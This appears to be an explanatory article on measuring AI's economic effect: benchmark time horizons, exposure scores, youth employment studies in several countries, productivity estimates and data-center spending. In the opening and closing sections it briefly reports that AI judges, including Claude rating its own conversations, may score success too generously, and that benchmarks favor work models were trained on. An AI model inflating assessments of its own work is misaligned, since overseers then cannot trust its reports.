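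The model that judges the tasks also makes errors. Random errors have little effect on a 50% horizon but a large effect on an 80% horizon. If the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 87.5% of the time will appear to succeed 80% of the time. At OpenAI's October slope, that makes the measured 80% horizon less than half its true length. Such errors could therefore explain part of Naam's gap.

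Rating errors that favor the AI would lengthen both horizons. Claude rated the success of its own conversations, and automated ratings can become too generous as models improve, as happened with the Center for AI Safety's automated judge. A few hundred conversations, spread evenly across short and long tasks and judged by the people who had to use the results, would show whether Claude's ratings are also too generous.

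Outsiders can do little of this checking because a few companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results. This protects users' privacy but prevents the groups from reading the conversations and judging success themselves.

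## Employment data

Payroll and tax records cover nearly everyone with a job, including people missing from AI companies' usage records, but they rarely show whether a worker uses AI. Most labor economists therefore sort occupations by exposure to AI and compare employment in the more exposed ones with employment in the rest, before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

### How economists score exposure

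Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published one of the main scores of occupations' exposure to AI in 2024. They had GPT-4 rate the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, and checked its ratings against people's. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It counts half if saving that much time would require extra software built around the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which count in full and four half, scores 0.6.

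*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses this score to divide American occupations into five groups. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists, software developers and chief executives. Sales, marketing and financial managers are in the next fifth, along with lawyers. Cleaners, laborers and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth.

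Economists at France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris built their own score of jobs' exposure to AI from 16,740 skills in the French employment service's job directory. According to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, AI agents rated each skill from zero to five by how well the generative AI of April 2026 could perform it alone. The economists then lowered the rating for work that depends on human contact or on expertise gained through experience. Bookkeeping staff score 99 out of 100 and childminders 1.

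The two scores are similar for clerical work but differ for managers. On the French score, an accounting assistant is about four times as exposed as a finance director, though the two spend the same amount of time at a computer. The American score puts accounting clerks and financial managers in adjacent quintiles, and chief executives in the same quintile as customer service representatives. A study's results for managers can therefore depend on whether its score accounts for judgment and personal contact.

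For young workers, the choice of exposure score matters less. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated their analysis with five other scores, and each time employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13%. Scores built from observed use give similar results. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the French score correlates strongly with Google's data on how people use AI. But every score puts desk work near the top, so anything else that hurt desk work after 2022 would produce the same pattern with any of them.

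A high exposure score also doesn't mean workers will lose out. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, describe exposure as "potential for change". In their labor market model, AI takes over information processing in office jobs. Workers who excelled at it leave for lower-paid jobs, while those who are better with customers stay and earn more.

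*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) projects that, with moderate AI progress, average wages would rise by 28% if every worker adopted AI, but by only 0.3% once the model includes adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers. Both papers simulate the future, so their figures are not evidence of what AI has done so far.

### A 19% gap without mass job losses

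Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers found no widespread job losses, and they cite several studies that reached the same conclusion, including tracking by the Budget Lab at Yale University.

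Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

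The gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months, slightly slower than its average pace since ChatGPT's launch. Over the same period, the time horizons of the best AI models lengthened several-fold. Firms may take years to adjust to new tools, but so far the gap has not widened faster as AI progress has accelerated.

A gap of this size doesn't require mass job losses. If exposed jobs had fallen only from 100 to 95 while the others grew from 100 to 117, the gap would also be 19%. A similar gap can arise with no change in total employment. If each group starts with 100 young workers and ten people take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, the groups end up with 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%.

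Exposed occupations employed 57% of the young workers at ADP's clients, so an 11% fall there reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 percentage points, leaving young workers' employment 2% lower overall. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, the firms would have had about 12% more young employees. The additional employees would equal roughly 1% of the firms' whole workforce, because young workers make up less than a tenth of it.

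The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic's usage records separate conversations in which people delegate a task to Claude from those in which they work with it or learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew about ten percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in delegation. Working with or learning from Claude had no such association, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with employment growth about 2.4 points faster per standard deviation.

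The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain from experience. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Consistent with this, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. The pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, so it could reflect something else about graduate jobs.

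### Fewer hires, and fewer departures

Young workers' employment at ADP's clients fell behind because firms hired fewer of them. Departures also fell, by at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have increased them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

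The French economists studied hiring directly, using administrative records on more than 1,500 occupations. The table compares their results with those from the United States and Canada. The occupations differ between columns because each country's researchers used their own groups.

| Measure | Period | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, ages 22 to 25 | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
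| French permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| French hires on all contracts, ages 21 to 29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −22.1% | +1% |
| Canadian hiring rate, ages 15 to 29 | Six months before November 2022 and six months before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the gap in permanent hiring between exposed and less exposed jobs narrows with age, from 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties to 3.8 for those over 50. Firms do not seem to have replaced permanent contracts with temporary ones, since hiring on all contracts also fell. The decline amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people in the most exposed jobs, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*.

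A 28% fall in hiring reduces employment by much less than 28%. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% among young workers in the most exposed occupations. If a firm with 100 young employees used to hire 30 and lose 30 a year, it would now hire about 21.5 and lose about 23, so its young workforce would shrink by only one or two people a year.

The fall in departures, which Journal du Net describes as resignations, also makes the cause of the decline in hiring harder to identify. Young people may stay in their jobs because other firms are hiring less, but firms also have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave. Part of the decline could therefore come from a cautious job market in which few people change jobs, even without AI.

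In Canada, youth hiring fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. Statistics Canada used labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and distinguished jobs that AI might replace from those it might assist. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the agency found no broad evidence of substantial falls in hiring or rises in job separations since ChatGPT's release. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said that US tariffs and rapid changes in immigration and population made AI's effect hard to isolate.

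Those other forces could hide an effect of AI, but they could also explain declines elsewhere that economists attribute to AI. Surveys also include fewer people of each age in each occupation than payroll records do, so small changes in the Canadian rates may be noise. Still, an effect as large as the French one should have been visible, unless Canadian firms use AI much less or an unusually large shock hit lower-exposure jobs in Canada.

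### Hours and pay

Exposure scores don't distinguish firms whose accountants use AI from firms whose accountants don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does, using surveys of workers in 11 exposed Danish occupations, including accountants, office clerks and customer support specialists. It links their answers to government records of earnings and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

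One study compared how earnings changed for workers who adopted chatbots and for similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Up to December 2024, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

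AI had still changed how people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which would explain why recorded hours did not fall. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written. Data on hours and headcount would not have shown these changes.

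Danish chatbot users also switched occupations more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few switched to raise the average. Ambitious people may both try new tools and look for better jobs, so chatbots may not have caused the moves.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots did not drive the fall. Firms that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at much the same rates as other firms. This is the most direct evidence that AI did not cause the lack of entry-level jobs, at least up to the end of 2024.

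A Banque de France survey identified nearly 600 heavy AI users among about 6,000 firms in early 2026. Alliancy reports that these firms' hiring of young people had been weaker than other firms' since 2022, but that their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The hiring gaps opened well before the survey measured AI use, so these firms may have cut back on hiring young people before they adopted AI.

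Comparing adopters with other firms could also miss a real effect. A bank without AI might stop recruiting trainees because it expects to buy the tools next year. If a rival that already has the tools also stops, the estimated effect will be zero, even though AI caused both decisions. The Danish records also end before most firms had AI agents that could carry out long tasks.

Pay has changed little in the United States either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small differences in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. For workers who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure.

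If firms simply wanted fewer young workers, that would normally push down pay too, but firms are often slow to cut pay and may prefer to leave posts empty. These figures also cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses, commissions and overtime, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are often exposed to AI.

### Customer service workers and managers

Employment of young customer service representatives has fallen in the ADP records, as it has for young software developers. Older representatives' employment stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

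In workplace trials, AI assistants helped the newest support agents most. But firms may hire fewer novices if each one works faster, and AI may also answer the simple questions that beginners used to learn on. Many call center workers leave every year, so call centers can shrink without layoffs, as Klarna did by not replacing people who left.

In Denmark, chatbot use had no significant effect on the earnings or hours of customer support specialists. This is compatible with the American result because the Danish estimate mainly concerns people who already had jobs, while the American decline concerns young people whom firms did not hire. If Freund and Mann are right, experienced support workers could gain as AI takes over record-keeping and leaves them with the conversations they handle best.

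The evidence on managers is thinner. Few people manage others at 22, so the gap for young workers is weak evidence about management jobs. Most managers are older, and older workers have not fallen behind across exposed occupations as a whole. Chief executive is also among the occupations in which people use Claude most to assist their work, a kind of use associated with rising employment for workers over 40. The Danish study did not include managers.

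On the French score, managers and professionals in business administration average 73 out of 100, compared with 96 for the clerical staff around them. Clubic attributes the difference mostly to the expertise and human contact that the senior jobs require. The score is based on the managers' own skills, so it can't reflect the possibility that some will have fewer people to manage if clerical jobs disappear.

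### Is AI responsible for the gap?

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the ADP study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused, but they did test the main alternative explanations. Their tests compare employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, allowing for other differences between them. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25.

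| Difference allowed for | Growth in most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt less exposed jobs more. The gap between more and less exposed jobs also kept widening after rates peaked. This argument is fairly convincing, although the researchers measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. Office jobs may have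 reacted differently in 2022.

Another explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% in 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5% before ChatGPT and 1.9% by 2026. Over-hiring may well explain much of the decline for programmers, but it can't explain most of the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 19.3 points, which fell to 19.0 when they left out computing occupations and 16.6 when they left out technology firms.

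Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation for weaker hiring of young people. Firms may avoid hiring beginners they would have to train over video calls, and most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the same method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted weaker hiring of young people, while remote work mostly did not. The results probably differ because the datasets do, so neither settles how much of the weaker hiring is due to AI.

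The two causes may also work together. The French economists point out that remote work led firms to write down their procedures in digital documents, which made the tasks easier to automate. Firms that used more remote work also adopted generative AI sooner.

Allowing for education halves the estimate from 18 points to 9, and the confidence interval then includes zero. Which estimate is better depends on why graduate jobs did badly. If a degree mainly indicates the kind of knowledge that AI can reproduce, allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect, and the 18-point estimate is better. If graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point estimate is better. The payroll records can't be used to separate these cases, because no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have degrees.

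The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, then fell by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the unwinding of a pandemic boom should have stopped once relative employment returned to its old level, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

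That is a good argument against the boom being the only cause, but it doesn't establish that AI became the cause in 2022. The fall averaged about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. One slow change that began in 2020 would explain this steady decline better than a technology that arrived in late 2022 and then improved rapidly, though two different causes could have produced similar rates by coincidence.

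Firms that use ADP may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at ADP's clients grew 13.2 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs grew faster than less exposed ones in the survey but more slowly in ADP's records.

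Part of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Without the weights, the national gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still about a third of the gap in ADP's data. The 19% figure is therefore a poor measure of young people's prospects nationally, though the decline in office-based industries appears in both sources.

The researchers also compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firms, so that a hiring freeze at one large employer would not look like an effect of AI. In the first version of the study, the relative fall in the most exposed fifth was about 11%. With improved data and the same method, it is about 5%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fall in the next most exposed fifth is about 12%. A larger fall in the less exposed group is hard to explain by AI alone, unless the exposure score ranks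 those occupations wrongly.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised study, acknowledges that these results raise legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers can't check which firms use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they compared states instead. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. A stronger test would link payroll records to each firm's AI use, as the Danish study did, and include data from after 2024.

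## From faster tasks to national output

AI could make a country richer without anyone losing a job if the same people produced more in the same hours. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labor and capital, so it doesn't rise just because firms buy more machines. Economists usually forecast AI's effect on either by estimating how much it saves on individual tasks and adding up the savings across the economy.

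### Adding up the savings

The usual rule for adding them up goes back to the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If processing invoices accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.2% less labor and capital.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to the AI of the time. About 20% of work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments suggested average labor savings of 27%, but labor is only part of a task's cost, so the saving on the total cost was 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, a gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Doubling both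 numbers would raise the gain to about 2.6%, or less than 0.3% a year.

### Anthropic's estimate and its revision

In November 2025 Anthropic applied the same rule to 100,000 chats from its usage records. Claude estimated that AI saved an average of about 80% of the time a professional would have needed without it. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of national pay, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the chats. If every US employer adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, labor productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, and total factor productivity about 1.1 points faster. The gain in total factor productivity adds up to about 11% over the decade, roughly 17 times Acemoglu's estimate.

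Most of this difference comes from the size of the saving on each task. Anthropic measures a gain as the natural logarithm of the speedup, so work done in a fifth of the time counts as ln 5, or 1.61. Dividing the decade's labor productivity gain of roughly 18% by 1.61 implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of national pay, a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6%. The rest arises because Acemoglu's 27% came from experiments with finished work, while Claude had no record of any time people spent checking or correcting its answers after the chat ended.

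Software developers account for 19% of Anthropic's projected productivity gain, general and operations managers for about 6%, and customer service representatives for 4%. Faster customer service would therefore add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, even if every employer used AI.

In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted its estimate for failures by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate. The estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using chat records and to 1.0 using records from businesses' own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* rounds this up a little, since the adjustment for failures alone cut the estimate by a third using chat records and by 44% using business records.

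Even the lower figures may be too high, because the adjustment assumes that a failed attempt takes no time. Suppose AI does a task in a fifth of the usual time and succeeds on 67% of attempts, as it did in chat, and the person does the whole task after each failure. The average time is then 0.2 + 0.33, or 53% of the original. The logarithm of that speedup is 0.63, about 39% of the original 1.61, which would cut 1.8 points to 0.7 rather than 1.2. Anthropic's method makes sense if workers can tell in advance which parts of a task AI will do well and use it only for those.

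The estimate also depends on which tasks count as affected. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million chats, and chose that cutoff because the result matched the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. If it had included every task with at least 15 chats, the estimate would have been about five points a year.

### Bottlenecks

The rule works well for small savings. For large savings, the result depends on whether people can use more of the work that now takes less time. For example, a teacher who plans lessons five times faster doesn't need five times as many lesson plans.

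Anthropic tested this by combining the tasks within each occupation with a standard formula:

job's speedup = (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Each w is a task's share of working time and each s is its speedup. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the teacher spends 10% of the week on planning and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the job speeds up by 1/(0.9 + 0.1/5), or 8.7%. At σ = 1, which corresponds to Anthropic's original method, the formula becomes 5^0.1, a gain of 17.5%. The table shows this invented example alongside Anthropic's national estimates.

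| σ | Teacher's gain | National gain per year, ignoring failures | National gain per year, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| 1 | 17.5% | 1.8 points | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 22.8% | 2.2 to 2.6 points | – |

Anthropic did not measure σ, so the table gives a range of estimates. The formula also keeps the teacher's hours on each task fixed. If the teacher moved time from planning into other work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 12%, so the lowest estimates may be too low.

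Economists were studying such bottlenecks long before generative AI. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies together the chances that each step goes right. Suppose a firm's bid for a contract has five steps. Staff get each of the first four right 90% of the time and the fifth, judging what the client wants, half the time. The bid succeeds 33% of the time, and perfecting the first four steps would raise that only to 50%.

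Charles Jones makes a similar point about quantities with his weak-link model, in which output depends mostly on the scarcest input. If AI did 20% of a job instantly and the other 80% took as long as before, the worker could finish only 25% more jobs. But automating half the job would double output, and automating 90% would multiply it by ten, so small gains now are weak evidence that later gains will be small. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whose work Anthropic cites, add that the remaining human tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper, so pay can rise until AI does the entire job.

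### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to measure this effect, because programmers' tools record each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

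| Stage | Activity after adopting AI, as a multiple of activity without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Using commits in the aggregation rule would give a gain about four times as large as using releases, because ln 2.8 is 1.03 and ln 1.3 is 0.26.

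Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, so the two can hardly replace each other. If code and human review had equal weight, doubling the code without any more review would raise output by 21%. Ten times as much code would raise it by 26%, and further increases would add almost nothing.

More new apps appeared from mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the store for Chrome extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people need time to find them. They note a similar pattern in publishing, where language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

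Adopters chose when to start using the tools, and some may have started just as a busy project began. To limit this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since one release can contain more features than before. The study covers little of companies' in-house software, which doesn't have to go through an app store and which managers may already be waiting for. In office work, records of the intermediate stages rarely exist, so nobody has made a comparable table for reports, budgets or sales calls.

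### Gains the rule leaves out

The aggregation rule counts savings on existing tasks, so it omits new products and new ways of organizing work. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines. In its November 2025 study, Anthropic acknowledged that its method could not predict how firms would reorganize or how much AI might speed up scientific research.

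These omissions could be large. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI resembles both a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, and an invention that makes further inventing easier. They also warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies. In one version of this delay, which economists call the productivity J-curve, measured productivity dips before it rises because the statistics include the money and staff time firms spend on learning and reorganizing, but not the know-how this creates.

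Early evidence suggests that gains from new products already matter. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at US companies for *AI, productivity, and work*. The productivity gains the executives reported were associated most strongly with better products and reaching customers more effectively, and less with cutting costs.

### What firms report

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. Fortune (2026) reports much wider adoption, 56.1% in August 2026, in data from the financial technology company Ramp. Ramp counts spending on AI by businesses that use its cards and payment services, so its figure doesn't describe US businesses generally. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that saw any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

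A firm can also buy a subscription without changing much about how it works. Among the companies that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of smaller firms' AI spending and 54% of large firms'. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had yet to build a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity.

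Baslandze and colleagues estimated AI's effect on productivity by asking executives how much it had changed their revenue and employment. A 1.4% rise in revenue and a 0.4% fall in employment, for example, would mean a gain of about 1.8% in revenue per worker. By this method, AI raised labor productivity by about 0.6% in 2025, and executives expected it to add about 1.8% in 2026. Executives reported larger gains when asked about productivity directly. The researchers attribute the difference to delayed sales and to quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect, though optimism could also explain it.

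Revenue can also overstate the national gain. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per worker rises while the rival's falls, and the country produces no more insurance. Executives at the rival are unlikely to attribute their lost sales to someone else's AI, so a survey would count the gain but not the loss.

### Building data centers

AI also raises GDP through the large sums companies are spending on data centers, which count as output whether or not anyone uses the computers productively. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that this spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He estimated that the spending and the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered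 the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Data center spending had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. GDP counts only what a country produces. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of a store that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to US GDP. Estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from 92% to what Goldman Sachs economists called "basically zero", mainly because they treated imports differently.

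Furman's 0.3% and 0.6% are one-time increases in the level of GDP over about two years, whereas Anthropic's 1.8 points would recur every year for a decade. Furman's figures also measure extra demand, not extra productivity from using AI. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is beginning to appear, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large" and leaves the gain out of the calculation.

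Spending on data centers can raise measured productivity even if AI hasn't helped anyone do their work. If GDP is 0.6% higher and about 0.3% more people have jobs, output per worker is roughly 0.3% higher. A fall in share prices could reverse much of that gain.

### The productivity statistics

US labor productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 0.7-point increase is about what Anthropic projected after allowing for failures and bottlenecks, but the period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and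 the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that most of the recent pickup has earlier causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, is more optimistic. In February 2026 he argued that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025 and that the United States was leaving the low part of the J-curve, as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. According to the article, spending on AI infrastructure might explain the growth, and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy but did find gains of about 30% in two uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026),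 in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

Large gains on some tasks can coexist with a barely visible national effect. In the Microsoft trial, access to Copilot saved office workers 1.3 hours a week, about 3% of their working time. If a quarter of the country's workers saved that much and used all of it to produce more, national productivity would rise by about 0.8% in total. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

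The statistics are too noisy to reveal an effect of that size. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of second-quarter growth from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%. If productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point from year to year, detecting a lasting increase of 0.7 points would take about 16 years of data, by the same standard used for small-business trials.

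Industry figures could help because they let researchers compare industries that use AI heavily with the rest. The US national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles, have no separate line for AI, so the bureau's paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* estimates AI's effect indirectly. The paper's main analysis found that AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs industries needed. The evidence weakened when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

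## Why no single number measures AI capability

Until productivity statistics become clearer, people who want early evidence of AI's economic effect look to capability scores such as METR's time horizon. Critics describe several weaknesses in this measure. Some change how long a model's horizon appears to be but hardly affect the growth rate across successive models, while others cast doubt on the growth rate too.

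### Tests favor the work that models practice

AI companies train their models heavily on checkable tasks, so a checkable test can overstate how well the models do at real work. In a post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa explained that to avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic practice tasks than the companies do, which he considers hard.

Whether AI progress has sped up may depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of them (the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch's own general index), reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML,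 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, though it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models and so could have missed a change. Epoch AI still warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin points to a less familiar chart in the original study, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, because the messier tasks are more like real work.

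METR's best reply is that models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. If messiness always halves the odds of success, and the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, then messiness shortens every time horizon by a factor of about 2.2. At METR's original pace, a doubling about every seven months, models would reach a given horizon on messy work about eight months later than on clean work. The reply is weaker for long projects. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Messiness probably reduces success more on longer tasks, which would lengthen the delay.

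Automatic scoring also raises success rates. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. A program can confirm that new code gives the right output, but a colleague also needs to be able to read and maintain it. But human judgment is noisy, as the disagreements among GDPval's graders showed.

### A scale without equal units

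Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the chart's vertical axis, which is in minutes. To say that progress is fast, slow or accelerating, we need a scale on which a gain of one unit always means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Capability may not be proportional to time. Similarly, sprint times are a good measure of speed but a poor measure of footballing ability, even though faster players tend to be better.

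METR's corrected estimates give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released three months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible. Measured by the 80% horizon, the gain was about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

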